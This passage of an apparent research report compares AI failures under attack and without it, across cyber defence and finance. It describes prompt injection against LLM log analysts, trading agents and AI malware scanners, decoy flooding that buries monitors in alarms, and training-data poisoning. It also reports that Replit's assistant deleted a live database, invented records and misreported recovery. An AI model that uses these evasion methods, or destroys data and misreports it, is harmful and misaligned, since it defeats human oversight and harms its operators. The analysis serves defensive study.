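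The proof applies only if the model learns the rule for the trigger solely from the labels on the poisoned examples. The defender also needs real examples of the trigger and full access to the model, and will probably start collecting examples only after suspecting a backdoor. Past attacks are one source of examples, so the more often an attacker uses a backdoor, the easier it is to reconstruct.

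### More alarms than anyone can check

A detector can raise an alarm for nearly every attack and still leave its operators unable to find them. Let $p$ be the share of events that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and $f$ the share of ordinary events that raise a false one. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

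Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. A million events then include 100 attacks, 99 of which raise an alarm. The other 999,900 events produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are real.

If the staff have time to check 1,000 of these alarms and can't tell which are more serious, they will find about 10 attacks. Together, the detector and staff miss 90% of attacks, even though the detector alone misses only 1%. The staff would do better with a detector that caught only 80% of attacks but had a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It would raise 1,080 alarms, and the staff could check nearly all of them and find about 74 attacks.

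An attacker can undo this improvement by sending harmless messages that set off the detector. The emergency-service agents had the same weakness. The table shows the effect of 10,000 such decoys.

| Detector | Decoys | Alarms | Attacks found out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | None | 10,098 | 10 |
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 10,000 | 20,098 | 5 |
| 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | None | 1,080 | 74 |
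| 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10,000 | 11,080 | 7 |

The detector still raises an alarm for most of the real attacks, but the staff never get to those alarms. In practice, they might also start to check each alarm less carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners and found that their supervision of AI agents depended partly on time pressure and on how reliable an agent had been. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), also based on interviews, suggests that people review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful, and lose track of what the agents have done. Neither study dealt with deliberate flooding, so they support the idea of less careful checking only indirectly.

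False alarms matter much less when nobody has to investigate them. A developer who filters training data can discard every document that the filter flags. With the same 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, the filter would remove 1% of the clean text and leave two or three of 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that were too few for the attack to work in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Real attackers would try to write documents that pass the filter, so it may catch less than 99% of them.

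### Why hostile settings may notice more

Operators who expect attacks are more likely to pay for monitoring. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched agents more closely when they saw more risk. In the review cited earlier, only 9% of the registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. A bank's fraud team may therefore notice a well-hidden theft sooner than a hospital notices an error in a risk score that nobody has tried to hide. This argument rests mostly on incentives, since nobody seems to have measured how often the same system's failures go unnoticed in hostile and benign settings.

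When attacks are common, the higher base rate makes each alarm more likely to be real. If one event in 100 is an attack, instead of one in 10,000, half of the first detector's alarms are real, so the staff have good reason to investigate each one.

Operators in hostile settings can also pay outsiders to find weaknesses, for example through a bug bounty, which offers money to anyone who reports a flaw. The competition on concealed attacks worked similarly. It drew 8,648 successful attacks with a prize pool of 40,000 dollars, or less than 5 dollars per attack. The organisers gave each AI developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States.

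Sharing information about attacks helps because attackers reuse what works. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Once one company reports an attack like this, others can search their records for it and may discover failures they had missed.

Attackers who have to try repeatedly also risk discovery before they succeed. Let $s$ be the chance that a try succeeds, and $t$ the chance that defenders notice a failed try and shut the attacker out. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. With both chances constant, the probability that the attacker succeeds first is

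$$P(\text{success before discovery}) = \frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,t}$$

Suppose defenders notice 5% of failed attempts. In the competition, 8.5% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, and at that rate an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding before being noticed. At the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5, the chance is 9%. A model that resists attacks therefore also gives defenders more time to notice the attacker.

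Attackers can avoid leaving these traces by practising on another system. Xiong and colleagues took a strategy that their program had developed against Claude Opus 4.6 and used it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, without letting the program learn from Gemini's responses. The success rate rose from 8% to 18% of 50 tasks. But practice on an easy target may not help against a difficult one. In the competition, almost no attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, whereas attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

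Defenders have another advantage against poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and that defenders can then adapt how they inspect the data and the model.

### When each effect is likely to win

The chance of noticing an attack depends heavily on how often the attacker needs to repeat the harm. If operators miss each harmful failure with probability $m$, independently of the others, they notice at least one of $k$ failures with probability $1-m^k$. Even with a miss rate of 90%, they have a 65% chance of noticing one of the first 10 failures and a 99.5% chance of noticing one of the first 50. Once they notice one, they can look for the rest. This makes it hard for a fraudster who needs hundreds of small thefts to stay hidden. At the same miss rate, a spy who needs to copy only one document has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If every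 failure looks normal for the same reason, the operators may miss them all, and the formula overstates their chance of noticing.

Better detection is most likely to outweigh concealment where attacks are frequent, victims eventually see the damage and defenders share what they learn. A large mail provider faces frequent attacks and can learn from other defenders, while a bank whose customers read their statements may meet all three conditions. Concealment is more likely to outweigh detection where an attacker can prepare elsewhere and needs only one success, especially if the damage changes nothing the victim can see. The ministry that receives one carefully prepared document a year is in this position, as is an army whose enemy saves a backdoor for the first day of a war.

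A hostile setting can have more unnoticed failures than a benign one even if its miss rate is lower. Suppose a poorly monitored benign system has 10 harmful failures and its operators miss 60% of them, which leaves 6 unnoticed. If the same system has 100 harmful failures in a hostile setting, a dedicated security team that misses only 20% will leave 20 unnoticed. The team would have to cut its miss rate to 6%, a tenth of the benign rate, to offset the failure multiplier of 10.

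## Cyber defence

Security teams use AI systems to classify files as malware or safe, flag intrusions in network traffic, sort alerts for human analysts, and review or write code. In each of these jobs, attackers write some of the system's input.

| Job | What an attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Classifying files | The whole file, provided it still does what the attacker needs |
| Flagging intrusions | The attacker's own traffic, including its volume and timing |
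| Sorting alerts and summarising logs | Log fields that record what a visitor typed or sent |
| Reviewing and writing code | Public packages, documents and web pages that the agent reads |

Hostile inputs may still be a minority. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that between 6% and 18.8% of Android apps are malware. But a classifier can miss malware only when it examines a file that an attacker wrote, so exposure is 100% for that mistake. The failure multiplier has no useful denominator here, because without adversaries there would be no malware to miss and the only errors would be false alarms. The multiplier does make sense for a coding agent, which can also do damage when nobody is attacking it.

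### Malware classifiers on later samples

By 2018, researchers had reported scores of up to 0.99 for programs that detect Android malware. The measure was the $F_1$ score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real, with recall $R$, the share of malware that the program catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Pendlebury and colleagues argued that unrealistic tests had inflated these results. They retested two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malware. When the training and test apps both came from the whole period, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. Training them on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016 lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32. In the first test, the detectors could learn from malware newer than the apps they had to judge, which no real product can do.

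Too much malware in the data can hide this decline. With 90% malware in both the training and test apps, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even on later samples. A program that labelled every app malware would have scored 0.95 on the same test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still lists unrealistic timing and malware proportions as two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results.

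In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used just over a million Android apps to follow the decline over a longer period. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never retrained them. The table shows results for the detector that missed the least malware.

| Test apps from | Malware missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
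| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The averages for the later periods combine years with very different results, but the false alarm rate fell as the detector aged. An operator who judged the detector by users' complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving, even though it let through at least half of the malware.

No security company would leave a detector unchanged for eleven years. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025) found that retraining whenever the malware had measurably changed gave far better accuracy than never retraining, and generally came within 1% of the accuracy achieved by retraining on a regular schedule. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 paper, reports that even retrained classifiers may not remain consistent over time.

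### Ordinary change or deliberate evasion

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) distinguishes ordinary malware development, such as fixing a bug or adding a function, from changes meant to evade detection. The figures for Android apps combine both, and legitimate apps also changed over the same years.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating them in *EMBER2024*. They trained a classifier on 2.6 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and September 2024, and tested it on several sets of malware. One set came from the following 12 weeks. Another contained only the files from those weeks that belonged to 75 families (groups of related malware) absent from the training data. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a public scanning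 service, missed at first. At least five products recognised each file a month or more later.

The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the classifier's average precision as operators set it to catch a growing share of the malware. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Malware in the test | Share of test files that were malware | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the next 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
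| New families from those weeks | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| Files that every product first missed | 2.0% | 0.57 |

The score of 0.997 isn't comparable with the other two, because high precision is much easier to reach when half the files are malware. The classifier did far better on new families (0.90) than on initially missed files (0.57), even though new families made up a smaller share of their test, which should have lowered their score.

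Age can't explain most of that gap either. The initially missed files were collected over all 64 weeks, 52 of which were also the training period. Deliberate evasion is a likely explanation, but Joyce and colleagues did not establish what the files' creators intended. They also chose these files because other detectors had missed them, including some that use machine learning, so a low score was to be expected.

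Defenders can train a detector on evasive samples as well as on recent ones. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) did this with a detector designed to adapt to drift, and cut the success rate of one standard attack from 28.6% to as little as 3.2%. However, the two kinds of training can interfere with each other. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that simply updating a hardened detector with newer samples restored its accuracy but weakened its resistance to evasion. Researchers at Skylight Cyber announced in 2019 that they had found a general way to get malicious files past a deployed product, Cylance's AI-based antivirus software.

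### Language models that read hostile material

Companies have begun to give logs, files and code to language models, which can explain in plain English what a suspicious program does. This exposes the analysis to prompt injection. An attacker can deliver the hostile text with almost no effort, because the defender's system records whatever the attacker sends.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, acting as a security analyst. They generated artificial logs, added hostile text to the malicious entries, and asked the model to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of hostile text against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each combination. On average, the text misled the model 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. One kind of text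 never worked on any task, which suggests the model rarely overlooked these attacks on its own.

An average over four kinds of text understates what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can choose the kind that works best. Against the strongest defence, the most effective kind for each task still succeeded 33% of the time in classification, 38% in summaries and 20% in recommendations, even though the attacks were static.

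Summaries were the weakest point. Without a defence, one kind of text succeeded 96% of the time. The summaries left the attack out or made it sound less serious, but almost never called the log entry harmless outright, so a monitoring program that looked only for an explicit false verdict would have missed nearly all of these failures. Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, and real logs contain errors and cut-off entries that could make the attack easier or harder.

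Attackers have tried to mislead AI malware detection outside the laboratory. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malicious program, apparently unfinished, that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The program contained text meant to make an AI system report no malware. Check Point tested the program on two OpenAI models, and the text did not work on either.

By June 2026, attackers in a real campaign were using a different approach, adding text to a malicious code package to make AI models refuse to examine it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), a report from the security company JFrog, analyses the package. Cohen gave the file to several AI systems. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen identified the malware, while every version of Claude he tried returned a refusal. Gemini identified it in the chatbot but not through Google's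 API. Cohen reports that in the blocked cases the model had begun to describe the malware before a separate safety filter replaced its answer. The test covered one file and was run by a company that sells security software, and the results may change as developers adjust their filters.

A refusal does harm only if the scanning system treats it as a pass. Cohen recommends sending any file that a model won't analyse to another kind of scanner or to a person. He also notes that text written to manipulate an analyst is itself a sign of malice.

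States may be using the method as well. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI system abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The malware shows its developers' intent, but doesn't show that the messages worked on any defender's system. These cases are also few, and the web scans described earlier found mostly crude attempts.

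### Coding agents as targets

Coding agents are attractive targets because they have valuable access and read untrusted text. Willison warns against giving an agent three things at once: private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. A coding agent may have all three, since it can read a company's source code, download other people's packages and connect to the internet. Meta advises developers to give an agent at most two of the three unless a human approves what it does.

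In 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a survey of the security of AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, coding agents account for most of the new data on attacks. The survey tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents, but this count doesn't show how often anyone attacked them.

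The survey also counts security advisories, which are public notices of flaws. The workflow tool n8n had the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. Only Claude Code and Roo-Code are mainly coding agents, and together they have 33 of the 118 advisories. Like the incident counts discussed earlier, these numbers depend partly on how closely people look for flaws and what developers publish, so they can't be used to rank the products by risk.

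Some incidents in the survey began with software that the agents or their developers trusted. One attacker published fifteen harmless versions of a tool for AI agents before adding code that stole data, so inspecting the earlier versions would have revealed nothing wrong. In another case, an agent's list of pre-approved commands made an attack easier because the agent ran them without asking for approval.

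The survey also includes a failure without an attacker, in which Replit's assistant deleted a live database, then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. OWASP argues that an attacker would use prompt injection to exploit the same permissions that allowed this accident. Limiting what an agent can delete would therefore reduce both accidental failures and those caused by attackers, even if it left the failure multiplier unchanged.

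Malicious packages in two similar attacks stayed available for very different lengths of time. In March 2026, a version of LiteLLM with a backdoor was available for three hours on PyPI, a public library of Python code. LiteLLM connects many agent frameworks to language models, and the compromised version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a malicious package on npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript, that contained text aimed at AI scanners. It was uploaded in February 2024 and was still available in December 2025, after 18,988 downloads. Koi Security analysed the package and found that vulnerability databases had flagged one version but not the later ones, which behaved identically.

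The LiteLLM backdoor was downloaded more than twice as often in three hours as the npm package was in 22 months. These figures include automatic and repeat downloads, so they don't measure the number of victims. But even a quick correction can come too late when thousands of systems update automatically from the same source.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the period between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in the previous year's report. The 2025 median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers.

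Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%.

The median could have risen to 14 days without intruders getting better at hiding. A larger share of slow, quiet intrusions could raise it even if each kind of intrusion took as long to discover as before. Mandiant suggests growing sophistication as a reason in Kutscher (2026), while its report, *M-Trends 2026*, emphasises the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024.

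These figures come only from Mandiant's investigations. Organisations that hire such a firm may differ from those that deal with an intrusion alone, and undiscovered intrusions have no dwell time, so the median can't give a miss rate. It also reflects a company's whole security, including its staff and other software, so a long dwell time isn't evidence that an AI detector failed. Mandiant still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

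Fourteen days may also be far too long to prevent harm. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Espionage intrusions last a median of 122 days, but many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so at least half of these intrusions would outlast the record of how they began.

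Outages without an attacker usually become obvious much sooner because the service stops and users complain. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers needed days to recover. One famous outage doesn't provide an average to compare with Mandiant's median, and less visible faults can last for years, as they did in the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

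Mandiant's ransomware cases suggest that an attacker's wish to hide matters more than the presence of an attacker. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they eventually have to announce themselves. In this respect, their attacks are more like outages than espionage. In 44% of these cases, the victim learned of the attack from the gang.

### Exposure, failure, detection and correction

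Cyber defence has very high exposure for its most important decisions, but its failure rate varies widely with the attacker's effort. Joyce and colleagues' classifier caught 94.5% of the malware from the 12 weeks after its training period at a false alarm rate of 1%, so it missed about one malicious file in 18. It did much worse on files that had evaded every antivirus product. A single failure rate for malware would therefore depend mainly on how many of these files the tester included.

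The miss rate is harder to estimate because a detector gives no alert for an attack it misses, so somebody or something else has to discover the miss. A company with several independent ways of finding intruders may therefore have a low miss rate even with a mediocre classifier, while a company that relies on one good classifier may never learn what it missed. The long dwell times for espionage make a high miss rate plausible for attackers who want to stay hidden. The rate is plausibly much lower for attackers who want a ransom.

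Correction can be faster here than in a hospital, since a security company can send all its customers a new model or a new list of known malware within hours. But the same channels can spread mistakes and attacks, as happened with CrowdStrike's update and the LiteLLM backdoor. Seven of the 53 projects in OWASP's survey released updates at least daily, which lets them repair flaws quickly but leaves customers little time to check each new version.

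## Finance: trading and fraud detection

Financial firms use automated systems to trade and to detect fraud, and the two jobs attract different adversaries. A trading algorithm reads prices, other people's orders and sometimes the news, then decides what to buy or sell. Rivals and manipulators can profit by feeding it false signals that prompt it to trade. A fraud detector judges whether a payment comes from the customer, and criminals with stolen cards profit when it approves their payments.

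### How spoofing works

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, and many traders use it to predict prices. If people are offering to sell far more than others want to buy, a fall in price looks likely. Spoofing means creating this impression with orders one intends to cancel.

A spoofer who wants to buy at a low price places large sell orders slightly above the current price, where they are unlikely to be filled immediately. Other traders and their algorithms see the extra supply and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys at the lower price with a smaller, genuine order, cancels the large sell orders, and can sell at a profit if the price recovers. False buy orders work the same way in reverse.

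Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded alone from London, used spoofing in the market for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that follows an index of large US companies. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he admitted the court's findings. One of his programs placed 19,888 large sell orders over about five years, and only 90 were even partly filled. While it ran, the price fell on average by slightly more than the smallest possible step, and his genuine trades were at least 1.7 times as profitable per contract as when it was off. He may also have chosen good moments to switch it on, so spoofing may not explain the whole difference. The court put his profit from spoofing at $12.9 million.

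Most of the algorithms that reacted to Sarao probably followed fixed rules instead of learning from data. A learning system that used the order book would have read the same false orders.

### The dispute over the Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of the loss in the next fifteen minutes. This "Flash Crash" temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

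Staff of the two US market regulators investigated the flash crash and did not attribute it to a manipulator. According to their account, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), a large trader started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, fast traders bought some of the contracts, then aggressively sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Such a program sells faster when fast traders pass contracts among themselves, because their trades add to the volume even if no new buyers have arrived. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, the CFTC, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

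In 2015 the CFTC accused Sarao of contributing to the conditions that led to the crash. For more than two hours on the day of the crash, his program maintained sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million, between 20% and 29% of all sell orders in the book. When he cancelled them at 2:40 pm New York time, they were almost as large as all the buy orders combined. He kept placing other spoof orders until 2:45.

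In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the trading by the millisecond and concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash (quoted in Fortune, 2016). The timing gives them some support, since the fast traders began selling heavily a minute after he had withdrawn his largest orders. He also switched the program on 3,653 times in all, including the day before, without causing anything comparable, so spoofing alone was not enough to cause a crash.

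Sarao's false sell orders may still have contributed to the crash, because two hours of them could have discouraged buyers before the large sale began. His admission doesn't establish how much they contributed, since he made it as part of a settlement and it concerns the imbalance in the order book, not the whole crash. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without him, so the crash can't be classified simply as a hostile or benign failure.

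### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because it had installed new software incorrectly. No adversary was involved. Courthouse News reported that the firm's computers sent more than 4 million orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders. The episode lasted 45 minutes and left the company close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

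By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold, so each 1% fall in their prices would cost it $35 million. It lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it took about 75 seconds to lose as much as Sarao made from spoofing in five years, though his profit doesn't measure all the harm he did to others.

The SEC, the stock market regulator, found that one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The company had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Fast trading and large positions made this accident as damaging as a serious attack. A hard limit on how much a system can trade per minute would reduce the harm from both accidents and attacks.

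### Trading agents that read false news

False news can also move markets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. US shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Brokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and these agents can act on a false report before anyone has read it.

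The same paper tested how often false news changed the decision of an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on 15 US stocks. False news changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 trials, while prompt injection did so in 14% of 3,000. Without an attack, the decision never changed in 150 repetitions. Prompt injection is an attempt to make the agent disregard its owner's instructions, but an agent that trades on false news is still following them.

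In a small test on three stocks, an attack using a single false news item still succeeded every time when the researchers added 240 other headlines, so that the attacker controlled only about 0.4% of the news the agent read. However, the added headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false report. The fact-checking agents described earlier were similarly vulnerable to one false passage in ten.

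Larger models helped only partly. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack when the false item was labeled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the item appeared as an ordinary headline, so a test that labels its attacks can make a model look immune. How the agents worked together mattered more. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time when analyst agents reported to a separate trader, compared with 74% when the agents debated.

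These rates measure changed decisions, which may not lose money. In a simulation over two months and six stocks, each account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Repeated false news that encouraged buying left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mostly because of one stock. False news that encouraged selling left them $309 worse off. The buying campaign also increased the accounts' largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points, so the victims took on extra risk even when they made money.

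In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss. They gave an agent $5,000 to trade about 100 US technology and other stocks, using real prices from one October. In one condition, they replaced news about some stocks with false stories.

| News the agent received | Return over the month | Largest fall from a peak | Largest share held in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81% | 2.33% | 39% |
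| Genuine | 11.59% | 4.67% | 80% |
| Partly false | 5.26% | 4.92% | 77% |

Compared with no news, genuine news added 3.78 percentage points to the agent's return, while false news subtracted 2.55, leaving the return at less than half of what it was with genuine news. If those figures held every month, reading the news would raise the average return as long as attackers interfered in fewer than about 60% of months. This estimate ignores the extra risk, and one month of results without trading fees is weak evidence.

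The studies are hard to compare because they define a successful attack differently. *Fake News, Real Crashes* counts any change in what the agent does or how much it trades. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), which examines teams of trading agents, counts an attack only if it produces the exact decision the attacker wanted, and excludes days when the agents would have made that decision anyway. The same attack could therefore have a much lower success rate under the stricter definition.

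### Fraud detectors and late answers

A fraudster can learn from whether a payment goes through. If a bank simply blocks every payment above a fixed limit between $0 and $1,000, each approval or refusal shows whether the limit is above or below that amount, so ten well-chosen payments could locate it to within a dollar. Real detectors combine many signals, and a refused payment may get the card blocked, which makes probing slower and more expensive. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters also retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. A company that trains its detector only on recent cases may therefore become vulnerable to an old method again.

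The company learns much more slowly. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators can check only some of the alerts, and that fraud that raised no alert is usually discovered when a customer complains. The customer's bank may then reverse the payment (a chargeback). The company has a reliable label, meaning a record of whether the payment was fraudulent, only after such a dispute.

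*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a bank took to block cards after the first fraudulent payment. The bank had blocked only 1% of the cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within the first day, so faster detection would have saved money.

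The miss rate therefore depends on how soon the company needs to act. Let $F(t)$ be the share of eventually discovered frauds that the company has found by time $t$, and $u$ the share that nobody ever discovers. The miss rate at time $t$ is

$$m(t) = 1-(1-u)\,F(t)$$

If every fraud eventually came to light, the miss rate would be 99% after an hour and 70% after a day. If 10% of frauds never came to light, the miss rate after a day would be 73%.

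The delay also makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose criminals make 100 fraudulent payments, the detector flags 60, and investigators confirm all 60 the same day. Customers report 30% of the other 40, or 12, within a day. The company then knows of 72 frauds, so the detector appears to catch 83% of fraud, although the true figure is 60%. If the criminals change their method and the detector flags only 40, the apparent rate falls to 69% and the true rate to 40%, so the early figures understate the decline.

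Waiting for more labels gives a better estimate of a fraud model's performance, but the fraud may have changed by then. Companies commonly wait 120 days or more to evaluate a model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). In that time, a criminal who changes methods every month would have moved on to a fifth method. Some companies estimate performance from the model's own confidence in the meantime, but the paper warns that these estimates are typically too optimistic when fraud changes. Companies can also watch for changes in the payments themselves. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that this can't reveal a change in which payments are fraudulent if the payments look the same overall. Criminals cause this problem when they imitate ordinary customers.

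A company may also never learn whether a payment it blocked came from a thief or an honest customer, because a payment that never happened can't lead to a dispute. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) discusses both problems and cites a study by Parreira and Prati (2026), in which models' measured performance across eleven datasets fell as labels took longer to arrive. Delay also occurs in benign settings such as lending, where it takes months to learn whether a borrower will default, but borrowers don't usually change their behaviour to exploit it.

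### Does market stress raise the failure multiplier?

In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) claims that attacks do nearly twice as much damage in stressed markets. Baviskar used loans from 2014 and 2015 to train two models to predict which borrowers would default. One was trained on loans from calm periods and the other on loans from periods when investors expected large swings in share prices. A simulated attacker then made small changes to the data on 2,000 loans for each model.

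Both models had a perfect area under the curve, 1.00, before the attack. The attack lowered it to 0.955 for the calm model and 0.912 for the stress model. The drop was 1.97 times as large for the stress model, which is the basis for the claim.

Missed defaults are a better test of the failure multiplier. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the study's percentages, for three cut-offs a lender might use to flag loans.

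| Cut-off | Calm: before and after attack | Calm multiplier | Stress: before and after attack | Stress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 and 8 | 2.7 | 6 and 21 | 3.5 |
| Conservative | 10 and 25 | 2.5 | 20 and 35 | 1.8 |
| High-risk | 15 and 30 | 2.0 | 27 and 44 | 1.6 |

The multiplier is higher under stress at one cut-off and lower at the other two. Accuracy also fell slightly more in the calm model, and expected loss rose more, by 334 dollars per loan compared with 320 under stress. The near-doubling therefore depends on which measure is used.

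The design has more basic problems. Nobody predicts loan defaults perfectly, so a score of 1.00 suggests that the data included information recorded after the outcome was known. Baviskar attributes the score to how clearly the chosen data separated the two groups. The stress model also had about 40% fewer loans in its dataset, so any difference between the two models could come from their training rather than the market. The cut-offs are also unclear. Baviskar describes the strictest as flagging the riskiest 5% of loans. About 17% of borrowers defaulted, so this cut-off would have to miss at least 71% of defaults, but Baviskar reports that it missed 4.3%.

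The study therefore provides very little evidence that market stress raises the multiplier. There is better evidence that other conditions affect attack success. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false news changed decisions on the same five stocks 70% of the time when the agent was set to trade aggressively and 28% of the time when it was set to trade conservatively.

### When many firms use the same models

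Harm can spread further if many firms rely on the same model or news feed. In the simulation of repeated false news, each item that encouraged buying led an agent to hold about $16,000 of stock. If 10,000 agents read the same item and 60% acted on it, they would buy about $96 million of stock. That is roughly half the value of the sell orders Sarao displayed on the day of the Flash Crash, but the agents' purchases would be real and possibly all in one company.

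Regulators have begun to look for this kind of dependence. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported that monitoring of AI was still at an early stage. Its report (FSB, 2025) included a case study on financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's finding that correlated markets and dependence on suppliers are particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are scarce. According to A-Team Insight, the report advises supervisors to watch for shared data or models that could make firms act as a herd, and to collect data on poisoning and prompt injection.

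The board's later statements give more attention to attacks. In June 2026 it consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026). The proposals include adding AI-related cyber scenarios to firms' tests and managing the risk of depending on too few suppliers, according to the law firm Linklaters. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the cyber risks of the most advanced AI models. The FSB (2026) said he had called on financial firms to make sure they could respond to and recover from disruption. He also warned that borrowing to invest, together with high share prices and optimism about AI, could worsen a market fall. These warnings don't include an estimate of how likely manipulation is.

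### Noticing and reversing the harm

Exposure can be very high in trading, because anyone with access to the market can place orders. One man, for example, supplied more than a fifth of the visible sell orders for much of an afternoon. Exposure is 100% for missed fraud, as it is for missed malware, and the multiplier has no useful denominator in either case.

The failure rate is harder to estimate. Attacks often changed the decisions of simulated trading agents, but the effect on their accounts ranged from a gain to a serious loss. A fraud detector's failures cost money more directly, though a company learns its current failure rate only after disputes come in.

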